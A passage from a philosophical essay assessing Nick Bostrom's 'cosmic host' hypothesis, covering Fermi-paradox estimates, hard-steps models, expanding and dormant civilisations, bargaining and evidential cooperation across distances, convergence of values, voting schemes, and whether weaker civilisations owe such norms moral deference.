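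It is less clear that the change should affect what anyone does. The expected number of simulated histories is 500,000 on either view, so the change makes no immediate difference to someone who cares impartially about the total. It might matter to someone whose values concern only her own branch. Bostrom also warns that most branches with other civilisations may have low weight. Many-worlds theory could then make it nearly certain that a host exists somewhere without increasing "the expected amount of cosmic host".

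### Gods and successors

A powerful deity would satisfy Bostrom's definition, and on some conceptions it would be unified by nature, so a theist wouldn't need to explain how separate members came to agree. Support for this possibility comes from religious belief, which Bostrom mentions but doesn't assess.

In *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, Lincoln Cannon (2024) reads Bostrom's whole case as theology. Cannon, a religious transhumanist who draws on Mormon thought, holds that the cosmic host functions as God. He considers this God natural, however powerful it may look to us, and finds belief in a supernatural God incoherent. He compares Bostrom's host, which may refrain from controlling some regions, with the Gods of Mormon scripture, who wait and watch while creating the world. He also argues that nobody can coherently trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman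 intelligence already exists.

This doesn't follow. Someone who thinks the origin of life was the hardest step on the path from dead matter to superintelligence could be optimistic about humanity, which has already got past it, and still doubt that anybody else has. Cannon would have a stronger argument if he relied on an infinite universe, where others would have succeeded however hard the path was. But a civilisation that can neither observe us nor act on us has little in common with the God of most religions except power.

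Bostrom's host also includes superintelligences that humans may create later. This requires only that we succeed in creating one, even if there are no aliens, and our successor might well dominate the host if nobody else existed. But its designers can't decide what preferences to give it by deferring to its preferences, because those depend on what they decide. If others do exist, our successor would be a new member of an existing host.

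### How many civilisations the evidence allows

In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues, "Where are they?" Our galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligence around each one should have produced many civilisations, some of which should be visible by now. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the puzzle comes from multiplying best guesses. Most estimates use the Drake equation:

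N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

Here N is the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy and R* is the yearly rate of star formation. The next terms are the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets in each such system, and the fractions of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology. The last term, L, is how long a detectable civilisation lasts.

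They show the problem with a toy example. Suppose nine factors determine the chance of intelligence around a star, and each could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we set every factor to 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is around 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we let each factor vary over its range, the galaxy is empty more than 21% of the time, because a few low values make the product tiny.

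Scientists' uncertainty is far wider. Sandberg and colleagues used a range of many tens of orders of magnitude for the rate at which life begins, because nobody knows how improbable the chemistry is. Their mean for N was 27 million, but their median was 0.32. They put the probability that we are alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. Accounting for the absence of any observed civilisations raised these figures to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy, and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. The low figures are based on radio searches of nearby stars, which have covered little. The high figures assume that an older civilisation would probably have settled our part of the galaxy by now.

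The silence mostly lowered their estimate of how often life begins and hardly changed their estimate of how long civilisations last. This supports the optimist who disagrees with Cannon, since it means the silence is little reason to expect humanity to fail.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the history of life on Earth instead. Intelligence took about 4 billion years to appear, and the brightening Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in about 1 billion more. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in the 1980s that it is strange for these timescales to be so similar, because evolution and the ageing of stars have little to do with each other. He suggested that intelligence usually takes much longer than a star's lifetime to evolve, in which case most planets never produce it, and it tends to arrive late on those that do.

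The model treats the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence as chance events that must occur in order. If all n steps are very hard, the probability density of any set of dates within a habitable period L approaches n!/Lⁿ. This expression doesn't depend on how hard the steps are, so steps that typically take a trillion years and steps that typically take a trillion trillion years fit Earth's dates equally well. Easy steps fit badly, because they would probably have happened sooner.

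With all four steps included, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assigned about 89% of the probability to rates that give an Earth-like planet less than a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of producing intelligence. At those rates, we would probably be alone in the observable universe, which has roughly 10²⁴ stars. But the starting assumptions already gave those rates 29%. The result also depends on allowing for extremely slow steps. Finding a second, independent origin of life would show that at least this step isn't so hard. The model leaves out SIA, which would reverse the conclusion.

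Biologists and astronomers still disagree over whether there were any hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose a model with none, in which complex life might have come late because the environment took a long time to become suitable. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* describes this alternative but defends hard steps, partly because they give the simplest explanation of why we see nobody. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested a version in which vertebrates and intelligence had to wait for oxygen. This made fast evolution more plausible, but they still put over 60% of the probability on a chance below 1 in 10¹².

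Recent estimates haven't brought agreement closer. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) treats our late arrival as only weak evidence that life rarely leads to intelligence. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) uses parameters that make life abundant and put intelligent life on about one planet in a thousand, but its results change a good deal with the parameters. No single figure deserves much weight when one in a thousand and 1 in 10²⁴ differ by twenty-one orders of magnitude.

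*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) also starts from hard steps, but concludes that civilisations will fill the universe. Many small stars will shine for trillions of years, which would give life around them far longer to get through the steps, so humans seem to have arrived surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues suggest that "loud" civilisations, which expand fast and visibly change the regions they control, will soon leave no room for newcomers. A civilisation that evolves in an empty region must therefore do so before the loud ones have taken all the space.

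They estimate that loud civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. On this account, we can't see them because they expand at more than half the speed of light. Their light doesn't get far ahead of them, so a civilisation close enough for us to see would in most cases already have reached us.

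Which of these two pictures is right may depend on how well planets around small, long-lived stars can support complex life. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that such planets are more than 10,000 times worse for complex life than Earth, which would remove much of the reason to think we are early. Hanson and colleagues reply that this prediction assumes life has to follow a path close to ours, when ocean worlds, for instance, might offer another. The dispute over hard steps also affects both pictures. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) cites the criticism from Mills and colleagues as a reason to model expansion with as few assumptions as possible.

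### A full cosmos with an empty sky

Even the most pessimistic of these estimates is compatible with a cosmic host. Suppose the chance of a civilisation around any star is 1 in 10³⁰. The odds are then about a million to one against finding even one in a region the size of our observable universe. But if the whole universe is ten billion times larger than that region, it contains about 10,000 civilisations, nearly all of which see no others. Our own existence doesn't count against this, because observers can only find themselves where a civilisation has arisen, however improbable that was.

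The physicist Max Tegmark reached a similar view by a shorter argument, which Sandberg and colleagues describe. If we have no idea how far apart civilisations typically are, we might treat every power of ten, in metres, as equally likely. We have some evidence that nobody else is in our galaxy, which is about 10²¹ metres across. There are only six more powers of ten between that distance and the edge of the observable universe, and no limit to how many lie beyond. So our nearest neighbours are probably outside the observable universe. The argument depends heavily on its starting assumption, which can't hold exactly because probability can't be spread evenly over infinitely many powers of ten, but it doesn't need any biology.

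The lack of visible alien civilisations is therefore weak evidence against a host, but much stronger evidence about what kind of host to expect. If civilisations are as rare as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think, any natural host in our own universe consists of civilisations we will never meet. If Hanson and colleagues are right, some of its members are expanding towards us.

### Who would belong

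Expanding civilisations are the obvious candidates. Stuart Armstrong, who also worked at Bostrom's institute, and Sandberg calculated that a civilisation could use the resources of one solar system to send probes to almost every solar system in a sizeable part of the visible universe. Civilisations that launched earlier would claim a larger volume and could keep later ones out if they wanted to. Hanson and colleagues think it would hardly matter if most civilisations preferred to stay at home, because the few that kept expanding would have a vastly disproportionate effect.

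A civilisation might also expand and then wait. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, call this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. Erasing one bit of information costs a minimum amount of energy:

E = kT ln 2

T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. The cosmic background radiation is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to the lowest temperature the universe allows, around 10⁻³⁰ degrees, and the same energy would be enough for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as now. A patient civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible would gather its resources and stay dormant until then.

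The hypothesis requires some civilisations to have matured long before us, solved their internal conflicts and learned to guard their territory while staying largely invisible. It also predicts that they would suppress natural processes that waste resources they plan to use later. So a sleeping host could still have preferences about how newcomers treat its stars.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a flaw in the physics. A civilisation gains from waiting only if it has to release its waste heat into the background radiation. Today's universe is full of matter at different temperatures, and a civilisation can use these differences to erase bits now without losing anything later. It would gain from waiting only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used it up. If anything, the cooling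 of the background radiation is a further incentive to seize more territory. The flaw removes the main motive for aestivation, although a civilisation could still have some other reason to sleep.

*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that exponential growth may be unsustainable for any intelligent species, so even a long-lived one might not colonise its galaxy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) considers machines that do spread but leave few visible traces. If astronomers see no vast engineering projects, that is evidence against civilisations that would build them where we could see them, but much weaker evidence against civilisations that stay small or spread quietly. Searching the Moon for alien artefacts might be a better test.

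Hanson and colleagues are pessimistic about finding quiet civilisations nearby. They calculate that, if loud civilisations grow out of quiet ones, there must be more than 10,000 quiet ones for every loud one before we should expect even one other civilisation to have existed in our galaxy. For another to be active there now, the ratio must exceed ten million, assuming that each lasts a million years. SIA favours high ratios like these, but this helps Bostrom less than it might seem to, because a universe can have many observers and still have few candidates for a host if millions of its civilisations never get far beyond our stage.

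### From existence to dominance

Bostrom defines the host by its dominance, so he needs to show more than that advanced civilisations exist. An advanced civilisation might be able to protect every living moon in its galaxy cluster yet have no wishes about anything outside its own territory. Bostrom says that a host may care about regions it doesn't control, either out of benevolence or because of how others will respond, but his evidence doesn't support a stronger claim than that.

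Another difficulty is how much of the universe civilisations can affect. If loud civilisations control nearly half of it, their preferences plausibly dominate it. But if there is only one civilisation for every million regions the size of our observable universe, each can affect only part of its own region, and less than a millionth of the universe is under anyone's direct control. Gravity and chemistry, rather than anyone's preferences, determine what happens elsewhere. Bostrom accepts that some regions may be physically inaccessible to every member of the host. He relies on indirect influence for those regions, but it would work only where there is somebody to influence.

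He could mean something weaker, that the host's preferences count for more than anyone else's. A host in this sense very probably exists if the universe is large enough, since the most powerful civilisations in it would qualify almost by definition. But we could then infer little from its existence about how anyone should behave, because its members needn't share any preferences. This problem is worse in an infinite universe, which would probably contain advanced civilisations that want every living moon protected and others that want every one mined, most of them unable to communicate with each other.

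## How distant civilisations could come to share norms

Civilisations with opposite wishes about living moons would share a norm only if something led them to expect the same conduct from one another and gave them some way to respond to breaches. Bostrom allows for hosts whose members fight, ignore one another or act as one.

A LessWrong essay breaks Bostrom's argument into a ladder of dependent assumptions, with the rationality of advanced civilisations on the lowest rung. How much the argument relies on the lower rungs depends on how the norms form. Neighbours who bargain need to be rational enough to keep a deal. Civilisations that can only imagine each other also need to reason alike, while simulators can impose a rule without the consent of the people they simulate.

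### Contact and bargaining

Bostrom thinks norms could develop among members of the host who physically meet, much as they do among people. But villagers enforce their norms by meeting repeatedly, which civilisations would struggle to do. Two civilisations a thousand light years apart would need two thousand years to exchange an accusation and an answer.

Sandberg, in *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, treats each expanding civilisation as a growing sphere, so that civilisations meet at borders whose shape depends on how common intelligence is. A simple case shows what such borders would look like. Suppose two civilisations expand at the same speed v, starting at times t₁ and t₂, and leave the expansion of space aside. The border runs through the places that both reach at the same moment. If r₁ and r₂ are the distances from such a place to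 the two home worlds, then:

r₁ − r₂ = v(t₂ − t₁)

If two civilisations start expanding at the same time and at the same speed, the border between them is a flat plane halfway between their home worlds. Suppose instead that the home worlds are 100 million light years apart, both civilisations expand at half the speed of light, and one starts 40 million years earlier. The older civilisation expands 20 million light years before the younger one starts. Along the line between the home worlds, the older one ends up with 60 million light years and the younger one with 40 million, and the border curves around the younger one.

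Sandberg lists flat borders and nearly equal technology among the things that would stop war. The two probably go together, since civilisations that share a flat border set out at the same time and have had about as long to develop. He also lists an advantage for defenders, and scorched-earth strategies, in which a civilisation that is losing territory destroys whatever the invader came for. He doesn't think mutually assured destruction would work at large enough scales, presumably because no attack could reach the whole of a civilisation that spans many galaxies.

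In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg explained why defenders might have the advantage. A missile fired at somebody on Mars takes months to arrive, and the target can move in the meantime. Around Earth, where everything is close together, missiles, lasers and debris would be terribly dangerous. So he thinks war is unlikely at some scales and not at others. At the very largest scale, the expansion of space would stop one part of a civilisation from even telling the others that it had declared war.

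A universe where defenders have the advantage would be peaceful, but its norms would probably be weak. Nobody could punish a civilisation by force, and its neighbours would find it hard to check what it was doing. Observers at a border can tell whether a fleet has crossed it, but at best they see a moon 50 million light years behind it as it was 50 million years ago. So contact seems more likely to produce a norm against crossing borders than a norm about living moons.

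Neighbours could still refuse to trade with an offender. Sandberg doubts that they would ship raw materials, because moving them so far would wipe out the gains, and he expects them to exchange information or services instead. He notes that such deals are difficult when the two sides can't act at the same time. Whoever sends a valuable design first takes a risk, because the recipient can keep it and never reply. A civilisation that did this could get a bad reputation, as a merchant would on Earth, but that reputation would spread no faster than light.

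Third parties might help. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, discuss the worry that two civilisations could fall into a Hobbesian trap when they meet, in which mutual distrust leads them to destroy each other. They argue that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many others exist unobserved, and that these others change the two civilisations' incentives. For example, a civilisation tempted to strike first might hesitate if it thought that others were watching and would treat it as a threat afterwards, much as the risk of gossip can deter a would-be cheat in a village.

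Some civilisations might come into conflict because of their values. In the interview, Sandberg imagines a civilisation that cares only about preventing suffering, next to one that causes some suffering but claims to make things better on average. The first would have a reason to take resources from the second, even if the two understood each other well. Bostrom points out that even enemies may want the same norm, as two countries at war may both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop. But an arbitrator that strong could impose terms that neither side wanted, and its rules would then be closer to domination than to norms. The same problem arises whenever one civilisation is much more powerful than its neighbours.

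Because of the delays, civilisations would mostly have to agree on policies rather than on single actions. In the example above, a commander at the border who asked the older home world for instructions would wait at least 120 million years for the reply, so the makers of the self-copying machines would have to settle their negotiating position before launch. *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* proposes one such policy. Humanity would broadcast what it knows about aligning AI and promise that, if we build an aligned superintelligence, it will act against any other superintelligence it meets while expanding that doesn't share the values of the civilisation that created it. The paper acknowledges that this may not be feasible. One difficulty is that the creators might have died out long before the meeting, leaving the superintelligence they built as the only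 source of evidence about their values.

### Control by simulators

Simulators could enforce a rule immediately, whatever the distance, but they might have reasons not to. Bostrom imagines parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject a serum that would guarantee it, but they refrain because they respect the child's autonomy. Simulators who wanted people to choose well for themselves would likewise have to leave them free to choose badly. They could still respond later, when their reason for waiting no longer applied, much as some religious views hold that God deals more directly with people's souls after death.

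A simulator's rule might not be a norm, though, because it would be about as clear a case of domination as possible. The simulated people also couldn't follow the rule without some idea of what it was. If there were many simulators, they would first have to agree among themselves. Bostrom mentions that a supernatural level of reality, if one exists, might coordinate all the levels below it.

Simulation could also affect civilisations that nobody is simulating, because they can't be sure they aren't simulated. A civilisation that runs simulations may suspect that it is in one itself. If it expects the beings above it to treat it as it treats the beings below, it has a reason to treat its simulated people well. Any civilisation simulating it has the same reason, and so on upwards. The norm could hold at every level, including the top, as long as nobody there knew it was the top.

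The weak point is the expectation that treating those below well will earn good treatment from those above. Those above might instead reward cruelty, or not care how anyone below them behaves. A civilisation with no idea which of these was most likely would have no reason to change its behaviour.

### Convergence of values

Civilisations wouldn't need to bargain if they all came to want the same things as they developed. Bostrom mentions the old idea that sufficiently enlightened individuals arrive at the same preferences. He also suggests that societies might be drawn towards shared values once they have AI advisers and reliable ways to redesign themselves. He doesn't think that present human disagreement is strong evidence against later convergence, because such profound changes lie ahead. Civilisations might also tend to lose control of their AI in the same way, in which case their successors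 might share a goal that none of their makers intended.

According to the LessWrong essay, the use of AI advisers could itself cause some convergence. Any civilisation that relies on one needs to be able to audit it, correct it and trust it in unfamiliar conditions, and these needs may push very different societies towards similar institutions. Those societies could still disagree on other questions, just as two countries can have the same auditing rules and opposite views about mining.

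Even civilisations with identical goals don't always share an interest. Suppose every existing superintelligence has the preference "I want high reward". As Bostrom points out, building another with the same preference might do them little good, because its "I" would refer to the new superintelligence. Civilisations share an interest only if they want the same state of the world, such as one where living moons are protected everywhere.

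Pursuing the same means does not guarantee shared norms either. Writers on AI have often argued that agents with almost any goal would seek resources, because resources are useful for most purposes. But two civilisations that both want the galaxy that lies between them have a conflict. It is also unclear how strong the tendency to seek resources is. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow modelled agents with randomly drawn preferences and found weaker tendencies, such as keeping future choices open and avoiding changes to their own desires.

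The astronomer Charles Lineweaver doubts that evolution tends to produce minds like ours. Octopuses have dexterous limbs but have not changed the world as we have. He thinks dolphins and octopuses lack radio telescopes because they don't need them, not because they lack intelligence. This is mainly a reason to expect few technological civilisations. It is less relevant to whether those few would agree, because any species that settles galaxies must be able to plan and organise large projects. But it could have acquired these abilities by a very different route. Animals often do well with simple rules that suit their surroundings, and a spacefaring species need not descend from animals whose rules included anything like fairness.

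The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom defended in earlier work on AI, is also a reason to doubt convergence. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might understand everything humans have written about the value of life and still want only to make paperclips. If the thesis is right, civilisations wouldn't come to agree just by becoming more intelligent.

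The thesis is about what is possible, though, so it doesn't rule out convergence, which is about what usually happens. A chess player can open with any of twenty moves, but strong players nearly always choose one of about four. In principle, advanced minds might also cluster in a small part of the range of possibilities open to them. But strong players choose the same moves because they all want to win, so the example supports convergence on means more than on goals.

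The forum essay *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* grants that the orthogonality thesis is logically possible. But it calls the thesis almost certainly wrong as a prediction about superintelligences descended from language models, because it expects them to carry the deep structure of human values. Even if this is true, it wouldn't give us much in common with an alien civilisation's AI, which would not have learned from human writing.

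Current language models provide a little evidence about how much similar minds agree. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* reports a test in which models had to choose whether to prioritise human welfare, reducing suffering or the presumed wishes of a cosmic host in 30 invented scenarios. Anthropic's Claude models leaned towards human welfare and OpenAI's GPT models towards reducing suffering. A Google Gemini model chose the host's wishes more often than either, though its replacement was closer to the others. These results are tentative, since most of the tests had only three runs and the models may have been reacting to the wording. But the models presumably learned from much of the same human text, and if they still disagree about priorities, agreement between species with nothing in common seems unlikely.

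### Cooperation without contact

Members of a host could also coordinate by modelling each other. Suppose a civilisation has things in its territory that a distant civilisation values, and treats them according to how it predicts the distant one will behave. If the distant civilisation works this out, it has a reason to behave well, even though no signal has passed between them. For this to succeed, each has to model the other accurately enough to tell whether it is keeping its side of the arrangement.

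Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) doesn't require such a check, according to *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections*. Caspar Oesterheld introduced the idea in 2017 as multiverse-wide superrationality (see the topic page *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*). It extends the case of the psychological twins to the whole universe. Chi and Aldred (2024) write in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* that, on non-causal decision theories, our decisions in a relevant sense "influence" what similar agents do, even if they never observe us. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden takes this to recommend acting to benefit the values of people whose decisions might correlate with ours.

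Suppose the makers of the self-copying machines want to mine a living moon, and a distant civilisation cares about life wherever it occurs. The distant civilisation wants to clear away some ancient ruins, and the makers care about ruins wherever they are. Sparing the moon would cost the makers 1 unit of value and give the other side 3. Sparing the ruins would cost the other side 1 and give the makers 3. Let p be the probability that the ruins survive if the makers spare the moon, and q the probability that they survive if the makers mine it. For an evidential theorist:

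- EU(spare) = 3p − 1
- EU(mine) = 3q

Sparing the moon is better if p − q is greater than 1/3. More generally, cooperating is better for the makers if it raises the probability that the other side cooperates by more than what they lose by cooperating divided by what they gain if the other side cooperates.

If p is 0.8 and q is 0.3, sparing the moon is worth 1.4 and mining it 0.9, so the makers should spare it. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.7, sparing it is worth 1.7 and mining it 2.1, so they should mine it. The other civilisation is more likely to cooperate in the second case, but it would probably do so even if the makers mined. Oddly, then, strangers who are kind by nature give the makers little reason to cooperate under ECL, because the makers' choice is hardly evidence about theirs. A causal theorist gives the ruins the same probability of survival whatever the makers do, and so always finds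 mining better by 1.

It might seem that a universe full of civilisations would make cooperation far more attractive. That depends on how the benefits spread. Imagine 1,000 other civilisations, and suppose that the makers' cooperation raises the probability of each one's cooperation by d. If each cooperator creates 3 units of value and the other civilisations share them equally, the makers can expect a gain of 1,000 × d × 3/1,000, or 3d, so d still has to exceed 1/3. But if every civilisation cares about living moons everywhere, then each moon that somebody spares may be worth 3 to all the others at once. The makers can then expect 3,000d, and d only has to exceed 1/3,000. (The cost of 1 is now what sparing a moon costs the makers on balance, since they care about moons too.)

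The calculation assumes that the makers care what happens in places they will never see, and that they guess correctly what others there value. If the distant civilisation would rather have living moons mined, the makers' sacrifice makes things worse for it.

The correlation is also open to doubt. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. Suppose the makers' cooperation raises the probability of cooperation by 0.6 among civilisations with the same values and by 0.1 among the rest. The first group passes the test of one third, but its members already want what the makers want, so they have little to compromise about, while the second group has something to offer but fails the test. DiGiovanni directs this argument at humans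 and early AI systems, though he thinks it probably applies to advanced superintelligences too. If he is right, ECL would mainly bring together civilisations that already share values.

Similarity also matters when civilisations are in contact. In *Identifying optimal decision-making strategies and determining effective messaging*, Fischer and Avrashi simulated encounters between humans and aliens as games in which each side has two choices. Players in such games are more likely to cooperate if they think the other side will choose as they do. Inverse's *What game theory tells us about messaging aliens* concludes that we should try to convince aliens that we think like them, perhaps by saying as little as possible. This tactic wouldn't work in ECL, because pretending to resemble another civilisation doesn't make our choices evidence about what it will do.

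It is doubtful whether ECL could produce norms in the ordinary sense. If the makers mine the moon, nobody in the other galaxy can blame or punish them. The makers learn that the ruins have probably gone too, but that isn't a sanction, because nobody cleared the ruins in response. In the 2024 draft, Bostrom describes cosmic norms more broadly, as cooperative frameworks or rules embedded in stable patterns of behaviour, and cooperation through ECL might meet that description.

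Blame could still matter under another suggestion in Bostrom's 2022 draft, that a civilisation might simply care about avoiding other civilisations' disapproval. Others can disapprove of a type of act without knowing of every instance, so the civilisation would be like a villager who feels guilty about a theft that nobody noticed. But people acquired their sense of guilt by living among others who could catch them. A civilisation that had always been alone might never have developed a sense of guilt towards other civilisations.

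### What the norms might require

Bostrom thinks we can guess some of the content of cosmic norms. His guesses are that we should avoid harming or disrespecting local instances of things the host probably cares about, promote cooperation that benefits all sides, and do our bit to uphold the cosmic order. He also thinks we should secure resources and later place them under the control of cosmic norms, which might mean preventing existential catastrophe and building AI, though he puts a question mark after this. We should be modest, peaceful, industrious and willing to learn. He adds that even very abstract norms might have a short version that anyone could understand, such as "Loving kindness".

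The LessWrong essay proposes a minimal set of five norms:

- Keep accurate beliefs, update them and avoid self-deception.
- Give some moral weight to every being that can be wronged, and more weight when more is at stake.
- Make it a priority to reduce extreme suffering.
- Cooperate with peers elsewhere, to the degree that one's choices are linked with theirs.
- Prefer reversible choices, and avoid locking anything in.

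Kanad Chakrabarti, who wrote the essay, also revised *Epistle to the Successor* (2025), a letter that asks future AI systems to be kind to life on Earth and looks for arguments that would appeal to any kind of mind. Similarly, any rational agent that is uncertain about a large cosmos is supposed to have instrumental reasons to adopt the minimal set. But the essay considers only reflective agents that have preferences about the whole universe and are already cooperative, so they will naturally favour cooperation.

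Cooperation appears in both lists and has the best support. It benefits neighbours with something to trade, as well as distant civilisations whose choices correlate strongly enough. The rule against harming what the host cares about also has support. Almost any way of forming norms leads to it, because it does not specify what the host cares about. It therefore protects living moons if the host values simple life, but may not otherwise.

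Accurate beliefs and reversible choices are useful for most goals, so many civilisations might come to favour them, but that doesn't make them norms. A civilisation can value its own accuracy and welcome a rival's mistakes. Caution can also be a disadvantage where civilisations compete, because one that waits to keep its options open may lose galaxies to others. And a civilisation that is sure of its values may want to lock them in.

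Impartial concern is harder to derive. Bargaining gives weight to those who can offer or threaten something, and ECL gives weight to the values of those who make correlated decisions. The microbes on the moon can't bargain and don't make such decisions, so they count only if somebody with influence cares about them. Simulators or a god could require impartiality, and enlightened minds might converge on it, but then its place on the list depends on what those beings are like.

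The priority on suffering shows the essay author's own values most clearly, and the essay acknowledges that people who reject this priority may leave it out. Bostrom does explain why many norms might take some account of suffering. He compares the conscious self to a village elder who has no strength of his own and keeps his position only while the villagers trust him. Pleasure and pain are how the villagers put pressure on him, and he can defy them only for a while. Such selves have so much influence on human norms that the norms tend to accommodate their need to avoid suffering. Alien species that learned from pain might develop similar norms for the same reason. This would explain why they care about the suffering of members who shape the norms, but not why they would care about anyone else's or why extreme suffering should come first.

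Whether Bostrom's remaining guesses are right depends heavily on the host. Securing resources would please a host that wants to use them and annoy one that wants galaxies left wild. Being willing to listen helps only if the host will talk. The futurist John Smart has imagined advanced civilisations that consider it wrong to send messages, because a message would make younger civilisations develop along the same lines and destroy the variety that makes them worth having. Modesty is sensible for a weak newcomer whatever the host values, but modesty alone can't be a norm for everyone, because some civilisation has to make the decisions that others defer to.

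### Who gets a say

The content of the norms also depends on whose preferences count and how much. Bostrom lists several conceivable schemes, including one vote per person, per country, per civilisation, per joule of free energy or per basic computing operation. Civilisations might also get more votes if they arose earlier, are more powerful or have certain kinds of preferences.

Imagine a cosmos with three civilisations. X has 10 billion persons and controls 1 unit of energy. Y has 1 trillion persons and 10 units. Z is a single mind with 989 units. Their shares of the vote would be:

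| Scheme | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 1.0% | 99.0% | almost 0% |
| One unit of energy, one vote | 0.1% | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| One civilisation, one vote | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Suppose they vote on a norm that protects living moons. If X and Y support it and Z opposes it, the norm passes when votes are counted by person or by civilisation, but fails when they are weighted by energy. If only Y supports it, the norm passes only when votes are counted by person. Y decides every vote counted by person, and Z decides every vote weighted by energy. X can affect the result only when each civilisation has one vote and Y and Z disagree.

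The schemes are also open to manipulation. Z could use some of its energy to run 100 trillion separate minds and would then have about 99% of the votes by person. Y could declare itself ten civilisations and hold ten votes out of twelve. To prevent this, the three would first have to agree on what counts as a person or a civilisation, and they would have the same reasons to disagree about that.

Bostrom warns against choosing whichever scheme seems fairest to us and insisting on it, because the cosmic order may already determine how much influence each civilisation has. That influence would presumably depend on how the norms formed. Bargaining at borders would favour Z, whose energy gives it the most to trade and the most to fight with. ECL might also favour Z, as long as its choices correlated with those of the others, because it could do the most for their values. If a simulator set the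 norms, it would have all the influence that mattered. In none of these cases would influence be allocated by number of persons. If values had converged, the scheme would hardly matter, since everyone would vote the same way.

Humanity would enter such a cosmos in a position like X's, or a weaker one. Bostrom thinks that anybody could probably contribute information and arguments without using up influence, but that a civilisation which wants the norms to reflect its bare preferences has to draw on a limited supply of it. X might get this influence from its own strength, from a norm that protects weaker members, from a rule that gives every member a share, or from a generous civilisation with influence to spare. The last three depend on the goodwill of others or on norms that X had no part in making. If influence is proportional to energy, X's own strength gives it a tenth of one per cent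 of the total.

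## Why a weaker civilisation might owe cosmic norms respect

Suppose that cosmic norms exist, that one of them requires newcomers to leave living moons alone, and that the makers of the self-copying machines know this. They could still ask why they should comply, since they had no part in making the norm and their own law permits the mining.

Bostrom offers one prudential reason and three alternative moral ones. The prudential reason is that what happens to the makers, or to things they care about, may depend on whether they comply. The constitutive reason is that cosmic norms are part of what morality consists of. The derivative reason is that ordinary morality requires the makers to show the host some deference, much as a visitor should follow house rules. The epistemic reason is that moral truth doesn't depend on anyone's wishes, but the host probably knows it better than we do.

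The constitutive and epistemic grounds rest on rival views of morality, so someone unsure which view is right may have some reason to comply either way. An error theorist would have only prudential reasons to comply.

### Norms that make things right

The constitutive argument runs as follows:

1. Moral truths are truths about the norms that communities actually have, perhaps after moderate idealisation.
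2. Humanity belongs to a community that includes the cosmic host, and this community has norms.
3. So those norms, or an idealised version of them, are part of morality.
4. So we have moral reason to follow them.

The second premise is doubtful if the host's members can't react to us or to one another. Even if we grant it, the argument has a problem familiar to theologians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* (2002) describes theories in which God's will helps to determine the moral status of acts, whether or not God expresses it as a command. The constitutive ground has the same form, with the host's preferences and agreements in place of God's will.

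In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. The makers could ask whether the host forbids the mining because it is wrong, or whether it is wrong because the host forbids it. If the host forbids it because it is wrong, something other than the host's prohibition makes it wrong, and the constitutive ground fails. *Euthyphro Dilemma* points out that voluntarists can't give this answer without contradicting their own theory.

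The other answer faces three objections. It seems to allow anything to be right, as long as the host approves. It also makes praise of the host empty, since a host that sets the standard can hardly fail to meet it. And if the host has good reasons for its norm, those reasons may explain why the mining is wrong without any appeal to the host's approval.

Bostrom could answer the last objection by pointing to norms that settle a choice between acceptable options. A country has good reason to make everyone drive on the same side of the road, but either side would do. Once people have settled on the left, driving on the right is wrong. Cosmic norms might do the same for two civilisations that reach an empty galaxy at the same moment. A rule could give the galaxy to the older civilisation or to the younger one, and either rule would be better than a war.

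A host with cruel norms, such as a rule that old civilisations may destroy younger ones for their raw materials, is harder to defend. Defenders of divine command theory, which holds that God's commands make acts obligatory, have long faced a similar problem. Morriston (2009), in *What if God commanded something terrible?*, examines three replies they might make and finds none completely satisfying.

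One reply is that God is essentially good and so could never issue such a command. Bostrom can't use this reply, because he defines the host by its dominance, not its goodness. Critics respond that even if God could never command a terrible act, divine command theory still implies that the act would be obligatory if God commanded it. *Conversational implicatures cannot save divine command theory* (Choo, 2022) defends this criticism against theorists who say the implication sounds strange because of what the sentence suggests in conversation. The objection is more serious for Bostrom's view, because a cruel host is possible.

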